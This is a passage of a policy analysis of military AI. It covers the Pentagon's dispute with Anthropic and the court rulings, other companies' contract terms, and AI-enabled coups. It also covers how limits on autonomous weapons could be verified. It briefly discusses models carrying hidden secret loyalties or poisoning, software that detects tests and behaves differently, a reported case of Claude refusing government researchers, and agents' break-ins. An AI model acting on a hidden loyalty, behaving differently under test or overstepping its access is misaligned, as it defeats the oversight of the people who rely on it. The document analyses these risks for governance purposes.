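The directive helps allies even though the Pentagon can waive it, because it makes an accident near their troops or towns less likely in ordinary times. Other governments can also copy its requirements for testing and training. It does less for a rival such as China, which cannot assume that the review will still apply in a war over Taiwan. Such a war would be an obvious case of urgent military need, so Chinese planners have to prepare for American weapons that never went through the review.

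The rule restrains the armed forces more when it affects what they build. If reviewers reject a weapon before it is developed, a later waiver cannot immediately supply thousands of units. The rule gives a rival almost no reassurance about a drone such as the Altius, which can already carry out a whole mission on its own, because the deputy secretary could approve autonomous use and the operators could then enable it by changing a setting.

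Writing the limits into law would make them somewhat more credible abroad, because Congress would probably have to debate any repeal in public. The United States could still drop the limits, and the law would not oblige China or Russia to do anything in return.

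## Limits set by AI companies and the dispute with the Pentagon

Even without a law or treaty, an AI company can limit what armed forces do with its products by publishing a pledge, putting conditions in a contract or training a model to refuse certain requests. The best-known pledges did not last. The strength of contractual limits became a question for the courts in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

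### Google and OpenAI change their policies

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to find objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

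After Google left, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work on Maven, which grew into the targeting system that American forces reportedly used against Iran. In February 2025 Google deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance, keeping only general commitments to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law. Two senior executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

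Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The revised policy still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people, but no longer mentioned the military. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was working with Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Each company had made its own rule and could drop it without anyone else's agreement, much as a defence secretary can rewrite a directive. A company that did so mainly risked protests by employees and bad publicity. A contract is harder to change because the customer has to agree, but needing the customer's agreement also lets the customer demand better terms.

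### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic at first worked with the military but excluded a few uses. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, with both prohibitions in force. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

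The weapons exclusion still allowed most military uses. Maven could use Claude to recommend targets in Iran, because officers made the decisions. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each recommendation and approved them all would probably not have broken the terms.

Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the terms. After delivery, it could not see what the military typed into the model, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. If a unit had connected Claude to a swarm of drones, Anthropic would probably not have known unless somebody told it.

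### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract to buy AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, that the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing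 the Pentagon's operations. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

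On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

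On 3 March he signed formal designations under two separate laws. Michael had written the risk assessment, in which he called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### The California ruling

The first law, Section 3252, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed the law because it feared that hostile actors could put counterfeit parts or malicious code into military equipment.

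On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition, because a company that openly refuses a contract term is not secretly sabotaging anything. Michael's four-page assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to delivered models, and the government produced nothing to contradict it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

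The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining concern was a lack of trust in Anthropic, which Michael had based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had denied the company due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand.

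The department also failed to follow required procedures. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and the record contained no evidence that anyone had. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with the company, and conceded that no statute authorised it.

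Anthropic lost one important claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The court also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. Lawfare had argued that if the dispute had really been about control of military decisions, quietly ending the relationship would have been enough.

### The appeals court ruling

The other designation used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge such orders directly in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, so Anthropic had to pursue two cases at once. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. In June the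 Pentagon declined to reconsider the designation, MLex reported.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and read ambiguities in the 2018 act in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority held that the possibility of Claude failing to cooperate when lives depended on it was enough, because the act does not require a hostile motive.

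The difference in wording gives the ruling some support. Section 3252 covers what "an adversary" may do, whereas the 2018 act covers "any person" who may sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority could therefore accept that Anthropic had no bad motive and still rule against it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act required the same malicious intent as Section 3252. The wording also supports her reading, because courts often interpret a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" by the examples before it, and this list begins with sabotage and malice.

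The courts saw the facts very differently, and the statutes do not explain why. Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential military operation would break the company's terms.

Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and given them little weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a comment to a software supplier, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

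The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. The same judges had written in April that the refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges found no due process violation because the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let it contest them.

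The courts disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was also ruling on a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, which are hard to explain as purchasing decisions. The appeals court was ruling on an order about the Pentagon's own supply chain.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, but National Law Review later noted no further action after her permanent injunction. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of military contracts, but other federal agencies may buy it and defence contractors may use it in unrelated business. By October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe.

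Neither court gave a supplier the right to impose conditions on a customer that rejects them. A company can refuse to sell, but the appeals court's ruling makes refusing more expensive. National Law Review warns that the government could use the 2018 act against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants. A large company with many civilian customers can survive that, but a start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors might not.

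### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI said its red lines included the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, which sound almost the same as Anthropic's. The part of the contract that OpenAI published is weaker, because it allows use for all lawful purposes and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

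Neither American law nor Pentagon policy requires a person to approve each attack, so this clause alone would not stop the department from using the model in an autonomous weapon that senior officials had approved. OpenAI argues that the contract holds the department to the rules in force when the two sides signed it. If so, those rules would still apply to OpenAI's models even if Hegseth later relaxed them. Outsiders cannot check this because most of the contract is secret.

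Google reached a similar agreement in April 2026, according to The Information, a technology news site. The reported terms allow the government to use Google's model for any lawful purpose. They include a statement that the model is not intended for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but they give Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted all lawful uses in February, and no exception has become public.

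| Company | General permission | Stated limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Uses allowed by its policy | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Google (reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
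| xAI (reported) | All lawful uses | None known |

Of the three agreements the Pentagon accepted, OpenAI's probably adds the most to existing law, because OpenAI runs the model only in data centres, with its own safeguards and with security-cleared staff involved. This rules out using the model to control a drone that has lost its radio link, a capability that jamming in Ukraine has made attractive. It does not rule out using the model at headquarters to pick targets and send them to drones that still have a connection.

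Amodei, whose company competed with OpenAI and had just lost the business, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. The California court recorded the remark.

A contract clause that only repeats the law may still have some value. Nobody outside the government can normally enforce a Pentagon directive, but a clause can give the supplier grounds to end the contract or sue if the military breaches it. The supplier has to learn of the breach first, which is unlikely on a classified network unless its own staff work there.

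A promise to follow the law protects people from surveillance only as far as the law does. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told the appeals court that existing law is inadequate when AI tools are used on the enormous sets of personal data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect. Days after its announcement, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" makes it debatable whether the clause covers information the government gathers while looking for something else.

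These agreements also made Anthropic's refusal less effective. The Pentagon still had at least three other suppliers after losing Anthropic, so the refusal did not keep advanced AI out of autonomous weapons. It would have had more effect if all the leading companies had held to the same terms, but competitors that agree on such terms risk breaking antitrust law. While OpenAI and Google took the contracts, some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

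### The case for leaving the decision to government

The government's best argument is that elected officials, not Amodei, should decide how the military uses force, because voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a use of force or refuse to fund it. If every supplier wrote its own exceptions, a commander who relied on five products might have to follow five sets of company rules, and a company could bar the military from using its product in a war that its founders opposed.

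Armed forces must also be able to rely on their equipment. In 2022 Musk, a businessman, decided whether an army at war could carry out an operation when he declined a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite network near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had described something similar in December 2025. By his account, the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. That would be useless to an air defence crew with one minute to decide. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The two accounts are compatible, because a ban with exceptions on request gives the supplier a say whenever a commander needs an exception.

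This argument justifies choosing another supplier, or demanding a guarantee that a product will keep working once the military has bought it, but it does not show that a company must sell for every lawful use. Democratic control is also weaker when the uses are classified, because voters cannot judge uses they do not know about. The department has considerable influence over what counts as lawful, since its own lawyers review its weapons and it can rewrite its policies.

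### The case for a maker's refusal

Anthropic excluded autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. An AI company has seen its models fail in ways that a customer may not have. Aircraft manufacturers similarly set limits on speed and load without being accused of claiming a veto over air operations. Later break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents suggest that the concern about reliability was reasonable.

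At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but unpredictability is also a good reason not to let a model choose whom to kill. That reason also applies to models from the suppliers the Pentagon kept.

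Companies are also ordinarily free not to sell, so one that believes its product will kill the wrong people is not obliged to supply it just because the use is legal. Most customers who dislike a seller's terms go elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon could reply that it tests models itself and understands battlefields better than a software company does. If independent tests showed that a model made fewer mistakes than trained crews in the same conditions, the argument that models are too unreliable would no longer hold. Amodei implied this by referring to what "today's technology" could safely do. His objection to mass surveillance, however, is about democratic values, so better models would strengthen it.

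Objections about reliability and objections about surveillance call for different treatment. For reliability, an AI company could state the conditions in which it has tested its model, and the Pentagon could use the model outside those conditions only after running its own tests and getting a named official's approval. This would use the company's knowledge without giving the company control over operations. Disagreements about surveillance are about what the law should be, and Congress is better placed to settle them than the company or the Pentagon.

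### Automated forces and the seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give a reason to distrust both sides. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others, including soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to help. If machines take over the work of these helpers, a few people who control them may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

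When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, for example, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within days. But refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

Automation matters because it reduces the number of people who have to agree. Suppose that an unlawful operation needs 20 units, and that each would obey with a probability of 90 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is

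0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

If automated systems did most of the work and only two units were needed, the chance would be 0.9², or 81 per cent. Real units do not decide independently, since one unit's refusal can encourage others to refuse and an arrest can deter them. The figures therefore illustrate only the direction of the effect.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take power. A head of state could insist that military systems obey him personally. A developer or an intruder could hide a secret loyalty in a model, which would behave normally until it acted on that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

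The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might secretly poison a model is close to the second of these dangers, although Lin found no basis for believing the company would do so. Amodei's fear is closer to the first. In a January 2026 essay, he called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

Davidson and colleagues propose limits for both governments and AI developers. Governments would require military AI to obey the law rather than a particular person, and would ensure that no small group controlled enough military AI to seize power. They would also buy from several suppliers and give legislators and courts the means to oversee its use. Developers would bar their models from assisting a coup, even one by their own executives. They would also check the models for hidden loyalties and protect them from tampering.

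It is difficult to build a machine that refuses unlawful orders. A drone can hardly settle a hard legal question in seconds when two courts spent months on whether the Pentagon had treated Anthropic lawfully and reached different answers. The requirement could instead cover only patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit an obvious crime. American soldiers must refuse those, but not every order whose legality is debatable. A machine might, for example, refuse to fire on a legislature. Even then, an enemy might try to trigger the refusal by making a lawful target look like a forbidden one.

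The appeals court's ruling creates a further obstacle, because if a model's possible refusal during an operation is a supply-chain risk, a company could lose its military contracts for training its model to refuse unlawful orders. The Pentagon could remove this obstacle by requiring such refusals in its own specifications. Excluding Anthropic also left the military with one fewer supplier of advanced models, which makes a hidden fault or loyalty in any of the remaining suppliers' models more dangerous.

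Some critics will think the danger is remote, because people still launch, repair and supply nearly every automated weapon, and the US military has well over a million people in uniform. Human soldiers have also obeyed many unlawful orders, so a machine that reliably refused the worst of them could be an improvement. Davidson and colleagues' argument is strongest as advice about when to require such refusals. A government can do so fairly easily while it still depends on soldiers, but a leader who already commands an automated force has little reason to accept them.

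## Whether limits can be checked and would hold

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude after delivering it. A rival government would know even less about the software in American drones, and it could lose a war if it guessed wrong. Before accepting a limit on automated control, it would want to know whether it could detect violations and whether the other side had good reasons to comply.

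### The same drone with different software

Inspectors under older treaties could often measure what a treaty banned. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

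Inspectors cannot measure a drone's autonomy by examining its hardware, because a software update can remove the need for human approval without changing the camera, motor or warhead. An army could send the update to a whole unit within minutes of the inspectors' departure. Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, conclude in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that it is virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option.

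Few armies would let inspectors read their weapons' software, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could design decoys to fool it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security trade-off. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful about rules for data centres, which are large, stay in one place and depend on specialised chips that inspectors could monitor.

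### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered an attack. Their method has five steps:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key with an identifying code, and the weapon does not work without the keys.
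2. When the operator orders the attack, a device in the console calculates a "hash" of the recording and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a similar device on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. The order has to come before the shot.
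4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. If the organisation later suspects an illegal attack, it asks for the recording, calculates the hash again and compares the two.

The devices are called "glass boxes" because their design is open to everyone. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updates the scheme with random checks and suggests waiting for months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the recordings no longer help an enemy. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would first send its data to the control station.

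Random checks need not be numerous. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 recorded attacks in a year and 1 per cent of them had no human order. If a check always exposes such an attack, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 11 per cent for 12 checks and 95 per cent for 300.

The method detects missing records and recordings changed later, but not an attack by a drone that the army never registered and could deny owning. A hash also cannot show that a recording was genuine when it was made. An army could stage one in which an officer presses a button after the computer has already chosen the target. An officer who approves every recommendation would also produce a valid record, though it would show how long the officer looked at each target.

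Jamming is another problem because the console needs a working link to send the hash to the weapon. If the link fails just after the operator has marked a target, a lawful attack looks much like an autonomous one. A state could therefore blame jamming for every missing hash. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves.

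### Control stations, radio links and wreckage

Inspectors could also compare the number of drones in an attack with the number of people available to control them. If a base has 20 consoles and 400 of its drones attack different targets at once, each operator would have to direct 20 drones. Altmann lists such a mismatch as a reason for a closer check, along with reactions that seem too fast for a person. An army could hide how fast its drones react by programming a delay, but it would lose some of the advantage of automating them.

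*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that large numbers of drones don't prove autonomy, because drones following preprogrammed routes can look like a coordinated swarm. Drones that change their behaviour in response to events are more suspicious. Intercepted orders may also reveal a plan to use autonomous attacks. Encrypted traffic between a drone and its base is weak evidence of human control, since an army could transmit meaningless data to imitate it.

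A captured drone's hardware can provide some clues about whether it acted autonomously. According to Kallenborn, a drone that cannot receive remote commands probably did, while the absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a drone could not have. The second inference is weaker than he suggests, since the Harpy has hunted radars by itself without one since the early 1990s. Drones with target lock usually have both a receiver and a capable processor, so their hardware is weak evidence either way. Encryption or a self-destruct charge can keep investigators from examining the software.

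In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test and store autonomous weapons. They expect inspections and national intelligence to reveal any programme large enough to be a strategic threat. This is plausible for a new kind of swarm that needs large field trials, but much less plausible for a drone that already follows lorries and needs only a software update to start searching for them.

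### Limits on what inspectors can count

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) suggest limiting physical features that are easy to see and hard to change. Several Cold War treaties did this by restricting whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads, because inspectors could identify a missile more easily than its payload.

| Limit | What inspectors can check | How a state could evade it |
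|---|---|---|
| Number | Drones in declared stores | Hidden stores, or civilian drones with added warheads |
| Range | Fuel or battery capacity | Larger tanks or batteries, or launches closer to the target |
| Loiter time | Battery capacity and power use | Larger batteries, or a second drone that takes over the search |
| Target type | Warhead and sensors | Software that adds new targets |

Inspectors can check a limit on a drone's flight time by examining its battery. A drone that draws 200 watts from a 100-watt-hour battery can fly for half an hour at most, and fitting a larger battery to every drone takes longer than updating software and leaves evidence. A limit on the types of target a drone may attack is much harder to check because a warhead that can destroy a tank can also kill a person.

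Physical limits also rule out weapons that negotiators might want to allow. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones targeting people could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Inspectors could check compliance with such a ban fairly easily, but Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones and would be very unlikely to accept it during their war.

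### Tests before witnesses

A state can demonstrate a weapon to foreign observers, for example by showing that it ignores a bus and attacks only the tank beside it. African states that buy AI-enabled weapons depend on suppliers' claims about how a weapon identifies targets and when it holds fire. George Gor and Kofi Yeboah propose that purchase contracts include conditions that regional centres could test, according to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit.

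A demonstration suits a buyer, who has the weapon and may be able to withhold payment. A rival learns less from it because the owner can load different software afterwards. The software may even detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Altmann also wants states to accept observers at military exercises, as European states have done. Observers could see whether crews have enough time to examine a target before approving an attack, but they would miss any mode that the army chose not to use that day.

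### Rules enforced by hardware

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to keep rules in force after inspectors leave. The exact version of the AI model in each autonomous military system would be registered, and a legal review would apply only to that version. Separate hardware on board would check each planned action against the rules, even if communications were jammed, and keep a record to send back when the link returned. However, the paper uses a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

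*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers tamper-resistant devices that could one day enforce commitments inside military systems, but calls the idea "quite speculative". One open question is how to translate a treaty into rules that a device can check, which is easy for "do not attack outside these coordinates" but hard for "do not cause excessive civilian harm". A device's owner would also have years to try to open it in secret, and could build some drones without one.

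Harack and colleagues describe a way to examine secret software without handing it to a rival. Two states would jointly build and guard a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, and nothing could enter or leave without both states' consent. They acknowledge that such a building has security problems with no publicly known solution. Even if the data centre worked, inspectors would need to confirm that drones in the field were running the software they had examined.

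### When cheating pays

An imperfect check may still be enough if both states value the agreement. To illustrate the incentives with invented payoffs, suppose that each state gets 3 points a year if both keep a limit and 2 if neither does. A state that cheats gets 4 that year, because the other can discover the breach only at the end of the year. Neither state keeps the limit after that, so both get 2 every year. Each state values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, a point the year after at 0.81, and so on.

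Cheating for one year gains 4 − 3 = 1 point. If the other state finds out, the cheater loses 3 − 2 = 1 point in every later year. Today, that loss is worth

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

If the yearly chance of detection is *p*, the expected loss is 9*p*. Restraint pays as long as

9*p* ≥ 1, or *p* ≥ 1/9.

A state that cheats and is not caught faces the same choice a year later, so the result also holds if it plans to cheat every year. If cheating yields 6 points, the gain is 3 and the chance of detection must be at least 3/9, or 1 in 3.

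Detecting one cheater in nine each year is not very demanding. In the example of 10,000 recorded attacks, 12 random checks would be enough. But mistaken accusations make restraint harder to sustain, because honesty then protects the agreement less reliably, and an agreement that may collapse anyway is worth less. If a false alarm ends the agreement in a fraction *q* of the years in which both sides are honest, the chance that it ends in a year of cheating must be at least 1/9 + 2*q*, or about 21 per cent when *q* is 5 per cent.

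Even certain detection might not deter a breach that could decide a war. Detection fails to deter cheating that yields more than 12 points, because the gain then exceeds 9. A surprise attack by thousands of drones that destroyed an enemy's air force might be worth far more than that, and a defeated enemy could not punish the cheater.

A government that expects to be at war soon may also care less about later years. If it values each year at half the year before, the future it would lose by cheating is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 point. Only certain detection would then deter cheating, even in the original case where cheating gained a single point. Checks are more useful when a decisive breach takes years to prepare, since the other side may discover it before it gives the cheater an advantage.

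The game also assumes that both states prefer a shared limit to no limit. Ukraine might prefer no limit because it faces heavy jamming and is short of soldiers, and better inspections would not make an agreement hold if one side did not want it.

### Conditions for successful arms control

Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts to control weapons from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties. They conclude that success depends on whether states want the limit and whether it is feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against what Scharre and Lamberth call its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to political stability. To be feasible, a limit must draw a clear line, armies must be able to comply with it in practice, and there must be some way to see whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few states' cooperation is essential.

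These conditions favour different proposals for different reasons:

| Condition | Ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Human control of nuclear launch | Agreement on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Moderate, and probably rising | Low | Very low |
| Harm to prevent | Machines choosing people to kill | Nuclear war by mistake | Unwanted clashes |
| Clear line | Fairly clear | Clear for the final decision only | Clear if it sets distances and signals |
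| Ability to comply | Good, except with people in or near vehicles | Good | Good |
| Ability to verify | Poor | Poor | Good |
| States needed | Many | Nine | As few as two |

Stop Killer Robots calls anti-personnel autonomous weapons a critical ethical and legal issue that states have neglected. The hardest part of banning them is deciding how to treat attacks on vehicles, since a drone that attacks a lorry also kills the driver. Negotiators could ban weapons designed to select people, much as the Ottawa convention bans mines designed for people but not those designed for vehicles. Scharre and Lamberth find that early bans work better when they focus on a weapon's intended purpose, because technical details change.

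A ban on autonomous drones that target people would be hard to verify because an army could convert drones that target vehicles by changing their software. Small drones are also cheap, so many states would have to cooperate to keep such weapons from armed groups. The ban could still stop open sales and training, which are harder to hide than a software change. It would be least likely to hold in a war between neighbours that both had the software ready.

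Human control of nuclear launch is also hard to check. Scharre and Lamberth expect that a state could not see whether a rival was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command. But most leaders want to make the launch decision themselves. If automating it is worth less to them than the 3 points from restraint, restraint in the game holds without detection. A fear like the one behind Perimeter could make automation worth more to them.

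### An agreement on incidents

The American and Soviet navies dealt with a similar danger in 1972. Their ships and aircraft followed each other closely and sometimes collided, as the destroyer USS Walker did with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan in 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement let both sides keep all their ships but required the ships to stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, use agreed signals and stop aiming guns or missile launchers at each other in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies were to meet every year to review how the rules were working.

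Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels and how armed autonomous systems should signal that they are about to escalate. An agreement could, for example, require a drone boat to stay 500 metres from a crewed warship, identify itself as uncrewed and keep its targeting radar off. Officers on both sides would staff a hotline at all hours, so a captain could ask whether an approaching drone had orders to come closer.

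The captain could measure the distance with the warship's own radar, without knowing anything about the drone's software. If an update changed the drone's behaviour, the captain would see it at the next encounter. In the game's terms, detection is almost certain and there is little to gain from a breach. The agreement between China and the United States to open a channel for AI incidents could be a starting point, if it covers military systems.

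Such an agreement helps only when both sides want to avoid a clash. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet waters. Rules on distance and signals also would not protect civilians in a town where drones were already searching for targets.

Other confidence-building measures reduce the danger of mistakes through openness and cooperation, without limiting any weapon. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and point to these measures as an alternative. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their uncrewed weapons. States could also deposit hashes of their attack recordings with a trusted intermediary before any treaty exists, so a state accused of an autonomous attack could later show its recording was genuine. If Congress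 creates the repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate, the Pentagon could share some of its contents with other governments after removing details that would help an enemy.

### Limits without inspectors

Sceptics argue that an unverifiable limit binds only honest states. Altmann notes that a US government commission on AI called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The usual example of the danger is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. Inspection powers may not help either if nobody uses them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspected violator, but none had done so, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

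Verification has also become rarer. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

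Sceptics also point out that some countries are more likely than others to be caught cheating. A country with a free press and a legislature that demands reports might have a 1 in 3 chance of being caught in a given year, while a secretive dictatorship might have a 1 in 20 chance. With the original payoffs, the open country would do better to keep the limit and the dictatorship would do better to cheat.

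Some limits have lasted without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much wartime restraint to fear of retaliation. In the Second World War, Germany did not use poison gas against countries that could retaliate with it, although it murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its camps. Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds.

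Retaliation is a weaker deterrent against breaking limits on autonomous weapons because victims have difficulty recognising a breach. Soldiers know when an enemy has used gas, and a surgeon can often recognise a wound from an expanding bullet, but a soldier hit by a drone cannot tell whether a person or a machine selected him as a target. Reciprocity is therefore more likely to sustain limits on visible behaviour, such as how close an armed drone may come to a warship.

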